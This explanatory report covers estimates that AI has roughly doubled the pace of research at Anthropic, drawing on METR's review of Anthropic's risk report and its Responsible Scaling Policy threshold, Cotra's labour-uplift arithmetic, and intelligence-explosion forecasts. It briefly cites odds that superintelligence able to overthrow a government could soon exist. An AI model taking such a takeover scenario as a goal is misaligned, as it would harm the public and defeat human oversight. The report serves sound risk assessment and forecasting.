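Anthropic had published lower estimates earlier in the year. In April 2026, Kwa notes, the company said that AI's effect on its progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling and was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

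METR also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

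Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will take extra precautions, uses a factor of two as a threshold, although the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance. The threshold has two conditions (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the increase, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

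METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in May, that the February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

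Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Part of the disagreement may come from using different baselines. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate from the earlier period, while METR used the trend from March 2024 to October 2025 and acknowledged that this may have been an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic. If so, progress could be twice METR's baseline and still less than twice the rate in the policy.

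### Cotra's inference from progress to labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two, because researchers supply only part of what makes models better. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first step goes from overall progress to better methods. Effective compute grows partly through chips and partly through methods. Let s be the share of earlier growth that came from methods, measured on a logarithmic scale, and let m be the factor by which methods now improve faster. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate:

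overall speed-up = (1 − s) + s × m

To double overall progress, methods must improve three times as fast if they supplied half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra gives this range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

The second step goes from better methods to labour. Researchers need experiments to find improvements, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. In a Cobb–Douglas formula, each then has an exponent of one half, so labour has to rise by the square of the increase in research output. Methods that improve 2 to 3 times as fast therefore require a labour uplift of 4 to 9. With a different exponent a for labour, the formula is:

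labour uplift = m^(1/a)

The result changes a great deal with a:

| Exponent for labour, a | Uplift if methods improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 2/3 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.2 |

The first row corresponds to the estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing models. Few people would believe that October's AI provided uplifts as large as this row requires. This is some reason to think that labour matters more than its share of spending suggests, or that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

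Cobb–Douglas also assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, with equal weights, extra labour could at most double research effort. Methods could then improve 2.5 times as fast only if researchers also had more compute for experiments than the old trend would have given them, or learned more from each experiment. At an elasticity of 0.8, a labour uplift of about 8 times would be enough. METR's finding, if correct, therefore makes a very tight compute bottleneck less likely, but it does little to rule out a looser one that would limit a larger workforce later.

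Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and new chips offset the growing difficulty. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks the uplift may need to be about 10.

The growth equation gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, β, the rate at which advances get harder to find, is 0.5, and the faster pace has lasted six months. If efficiency improved at twice the normal rate, it is now 1.7 times what it would have been, and the required labour uplift rises from 4 to about 7. At 2.5 times the normal rate, the required uplift rises from 6.3 to about 14. Cotra's figure of 10 is between 7 and 14, though a different value of β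 or a longer period would change these estimates considerably.

The uplift of 10 means that researchers work 10 times as fast, not that each has nine more people helping. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure of about 12, but this offers little support because it comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The figure is still compatible with METR's result. Using Cotra's exponent, a true labour uplift of 12 would make methods improve about 3.5 times as fast and speed up overall progress by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6.

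A tenfold uplift would also roughly match Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, 15 per cent per index point, over a gain of 16 points. But Anthropic's models have improved since that calculation, and over a gain of 25 points, for example, a tenfold uplift would be less than 10 per cent per point.

### Starting from labour instead

Redwood Research had made the same conversion in the opposite direction, starting from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. Under the demanding definition Redwood proposed, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed, without getting tired. Redwood estimated that such a speed-up would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast.

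Cotra's assumptions give a slightly lower estimate than Redwood's for the same fourfold uplift. Methods would improve twice as fast, and overall progress would be 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, depending on how much of it comes from methods. If the exponent for labour is 0.55 and methods supply two thirds of progress, overall progress would be 1.76 times as fast, almost exactly Redwood's figure. Redwood and Cotra therefore differ little on how labour turns into progress, but Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was providing a fourfold uplift. METR's assessment came later and covers more capable models, so Redwood could have been right about Mythos Preview even if the uplift exceeded 4 by October.

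The exponent of 0.55 comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa cites:

research speed-up = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

Kwa used it in July 2026 to estimate that Anthropic would need a labour uplift of about 3.5 to double its research speed. The table above gives 5.3 for the same exponent when methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast. The lower figure comes from treating faster research as faster overall progress, while the higher one allows for the part of progress that comes directly from larger training runs. Published estimates of labour uplift can be compared only if they use the same measure of progress.

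Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents in the second quarter was only 2.5. With an exponent of 0.55 and methods supplying two thirds of progress, that would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.4. For progress to have sped up by METR's factor of two, AI must have helped with more than code, AI must have become much more useful by October, or other causes must have contributed. All three are plausible, and Anthropic's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress might show how much each contributed, since they directly measure the middle step of Cotra's argument.

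Kwa also points out that a threshold based on AI's own contribution can miss a large rise in research effort. If compute grew eightfold in two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, Greenblatt's formula would give 5.1 times as much research effort, although AI's help accounted for only a factor of two. Progress would speed up by less than that, because some of the extra effort would only offset the increasing difficulty of the problems.

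### Public data and an earlier acceleration

Epoch AI found a clear earlier acceleration in several measures of AI capability, which seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. People developed the training method behind those models when AI could do little research of its own, so a faster trend does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. Another new training method could have produced some of the increase that METR measured. METR's evidence against this is its judgement about causes, not the AECI trend.

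However, the earlier acceleration does not simply explain the later one. Most of METR's baseline period falls after reasoning models arrived, so the increase METR found comes on top of much of the gain from those models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify, and METR's assessment has the same limitation.

In September 2026, Naam examined public data and saw no runaway acceleration. METR had not yet published its analysis of Anthropic's unreleased models. That analysis includes data through October, and the data on these models are the main evidence against a one-time jump. METR's data are later and more complete than Naam's, so they deserve more weight on whether Anthropic has sped up at all.

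They do not refute Naam's main point. METR's headline figure compares the slopes of two periods, and a single year of scores this uncertain cannot show whether the trend is still getting steeper. If Cotra is right that AI's contribution must keep growing just to keep the pace doubled, the feedback could be getting stronger without showing up in the trend.

Two weeks after its assessment of Anthropic, METR published further evidence from its own tests of publicly available models. These tests do not depend on Anthropic's data. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

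## Forecasts and expert disagreement

Forecasters turn measurements such as METR's into dates by choosing a milestone, finding a measure that tracks progress towards it, and extending the trend. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, does this every few months. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

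The group first based its dates for an automated coder on METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say this approach has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will steepen. The group now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. It subtracts 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help, and estimates how long the remainder takes to double. If uplift were 1.5 and the remainder doubled every six months, uplift would reach 5 in a year and a half. If an automated coder required an uplift of 9 instead of 5, it would arrive six months later.

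According to a comment on Interconnects, AI 2027 first estimates how long people would need to get from automated coding to automated research without AI's help, perhaps five years. It then adjusts for how much AI would speed up the work. If AI made the work five times faster on average, it would take one year.

### Davidson and Houlden's model

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from a laboratory that has already automated its research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they suppose that the laboratory replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They hold its chips fixed and simulate what better software alone would achieve. Software "doubles" when it improves by as much as having twice as many AI researchers would be worth, which they estimate had been happening every three months. After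 each doubling:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to research effort, and p is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. At the median values, 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p, each doubling of software efficiency at first takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. But r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limits of software efficiency. It drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits, and progress then slows.

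Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human-level AI research workforce would initially speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Five researchers had earlier estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress. Their answers imply that software would improve about 10 times as fast, or 28 times when they estimated each source of the gain separately. A simple economic formula gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below these figures partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

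The distance to the limits is much harder to estimate. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the AI researchers takes 10^28, so training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. They also list ways to learn more efficiently than people do, such as better teaching material and algorithms free of biological constraints. They first estimated that these could improve on human efficiency by a factor of up to 10^14, then lowered the figure to 10^10 because it seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice. Allowing for uncertainty in both steps, they put the limits 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of AI progress.

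With every input at its median, these equations give about 4.4 years of AI progress in the first twelve months. The table shows how this estimate changes when one input moves to either end of its range.

| Input changed | Progress in first year at lowest value | Progress in first year at highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (2 or 32 times) | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Returns to research effort, r (0.4 or 3.6) | 1.0 years | 11 years |
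| Distance to limits (6 or 16 years) | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to growing compute, so with chips fixed, a twofold speed-up in software progress only maintains the old pace. If r is 0.4, an eightfold speed-up fades so quickly that the year brings no more progress than usual. If r is 3.6, software reaches its limits before the year is over. Changing p within its range of 0.15 to 0.6 moves the result by less than 0.2 years, because p has little effect when r is close to 1.

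Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with random values from these ranges:

| Amount of AI progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, probably because this variant starts with a higher r and further from the limits.

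These are probabilities of a fast explosion once AI has automated research, if nobody pauses it. They are not forecasts of when research will be automated. They also depend heavily on judgement. The median r of 1.2 comes from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which a series of adjustments raised to 4 and then lowered. Davidson and Houlden assume that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, although the available data cannot show whether it is above or below 1. They advise readers to trust one significant figure at most.

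### The AI Futures Project's November update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress a lot. By "replace" they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029.

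The main reason for the change was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | When AI could replace the best researchers |
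|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

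The earliest date deserves the least weight because it comes from the few model runs that matched a result the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance. The model may well be wrong, and those runs may also be wrong about the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up from AI in May, the predicted date moved later.

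METR's estimate may also be too high. If Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, and AI's share of the increase were unchanged, AI would be speeding up progress about 1.2-fold. This matches the figure for May, so most of the surprise would disappear. The simple extrapolations would still point to 2027 or 2028, but they assume recent trends will continue up to a level of research ability that no AI has reached.

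### Erdil's slower view

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed these forecasts with Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's probability of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, though Erdil said 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

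Erdil mainly doubts that software alone can drive an explosion. For that to happen, better AI would have to increase what can be achieved with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data by many factors of ten before the feedback faded. Erdil describes the result as something like ten years of progress in six months, and thinks the evidence is too weak to make that likely. Kokotajlo expects, by a small margin, that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He thinks today's weaknesses, such as AI needing far more data than people need, would disappear fairly quickly as research sped up.

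Erdil is closer to Davidson and Houlden than to Kokotajlo. Davidson and Houlden give an 18 per cent chance of ten years' progress in one year, assuming that AI has already automated research. Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent also accounts for the chance that AI doesn't automate research in time. The comparison is loose because Erdil described the event informally, but it suggests that people can accept much of the reasoning behind an intelligence explosion and still think one unlikely this decade.

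Others fall in between. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). His estimate is not directly comparable with Erdil's, which concerns a different event and a longer deadline.

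### Why the same evidence divides experts

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, brought people with opposing views together in July 2025. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe the workshop. Their co-authors include Steve Newman, who had argued that the explosion might never happen, and Thomas Larsen, who helped to write AI 2027. They found that participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds:

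| Picture | What happens as AI automates more research |
|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain speeds up the next, and AI soon overcomes the remaining bottlenecks |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to keep the gains compounding |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and hold back everything else |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do |

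All four forecasts are compatible with AI writing most of a laboratory's code. They differ over what comes next, and people who expect slow progress and people who expect fast progress can each explain away evidence against their view. In 2025, for example, AI was poor at using a mouse and keyboard. The first group could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the second could blame the software connecting the AI to the computer. Similarly, if the share of automated tasks grows, people who expect fast progress can see acceleration, but people who expect slow progress can reply that AI is doing the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, and will soon run out of them.

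Toner and colleagues therefore doubt that new data will settle the argument in advance, but the participants did agree on what would be worth watching. They especially valued evidence on whether AI can:

- finish tasks that take people months
- handle messy tasks with unclear goals
- learn new facts and skills as it works

They wanted to know how large and sophisticated the tasks that companies gave to AI were, how fast the companies' training methods were improving, and what their researchers had noticed. Some other signs bear more directly on the four pictures. If people keep having to take on new kinds of research work, that favours the expanding pie. If a company gives more of its compute to experiments that AI designed, its leaders probably trust AI's research taste.

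There may be little warning before AI can do the highest-level research tasks. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in levels, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They suggest timing how quickly AI moves through the lower levels, though that helps only if the upper ones are not much harder.

METR's study of Anthropic has since provided several of these observations, and the two sides can still disagree about what they mean. People who expect an intelligence explosion would predict the acceleration it measured. But the acceleration was on well-specified tasks, so people who expect Amdahl's law to apply would also predict it, before harder tasks begin to limit progress. A lasting rise in the pace of progress while people made fewer and fewer of the choices would be difficult to explain by Amdahl's law.

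### Shared evidence and past forecasts

Several forecasts pointing to 2027 are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are not independent. The AI Futures Project uses Davidson's model as one of its methods, and Forethought used interviews and estimates from AI 2027 to choose its initial speed-up. Most of the methods in the November update depend on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early.

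Forecasters who use the same data can still disagree. Davidson and Houlden drew heavily on estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Yet in 2025, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu and his co-founder Erdil had AI timelines of 2045 or later and did not think an intelligence explosion was plausible. A forecast mostly adds its author's judgement about how to extrapolate from the data, so the author's track record is important.

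Kokotajlo's forecasting record is unusually good. In 2021 he wrote an account of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the first four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, so his assessment is not independent.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had at first run at about 65 per cent of the pace AI 2027 predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Progress varied widely between measures. According to a discussion on Newman's blog, Second Thoughts, AI's uplift to research was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted, while the revenue of leading companies was at 80 per cent and later overtook the prediction.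 By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion had thus gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months. This may reflect how fast AI changed, how badly people can measure uplift, or both.

The group's dates have moved back and forth as well. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave 2027 as the most likely single year, with median dates somewhat later. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update brought the later milestone of automated research into 2027. Forecasters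 should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but dates that shift by a year or more within months are uncertain by at least that much.

Sceptics have erred in the other direction. In a 2025 conversation published by Epoch AI, Erdil said that some of his 2023 forecasts had been too conservative, notably about mathematics. He has since gone from thinking an explosion implausible to giving it a chance of up to one in five.

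These records show that good forecasters can be roughly right about benchmarks and revenue a few years ahead, but wrong by a large factor about how much AI helps researchers. The records all cover a period when people still directed AI research, so nobody has a record of forecasting what happens once AI does the research itself.
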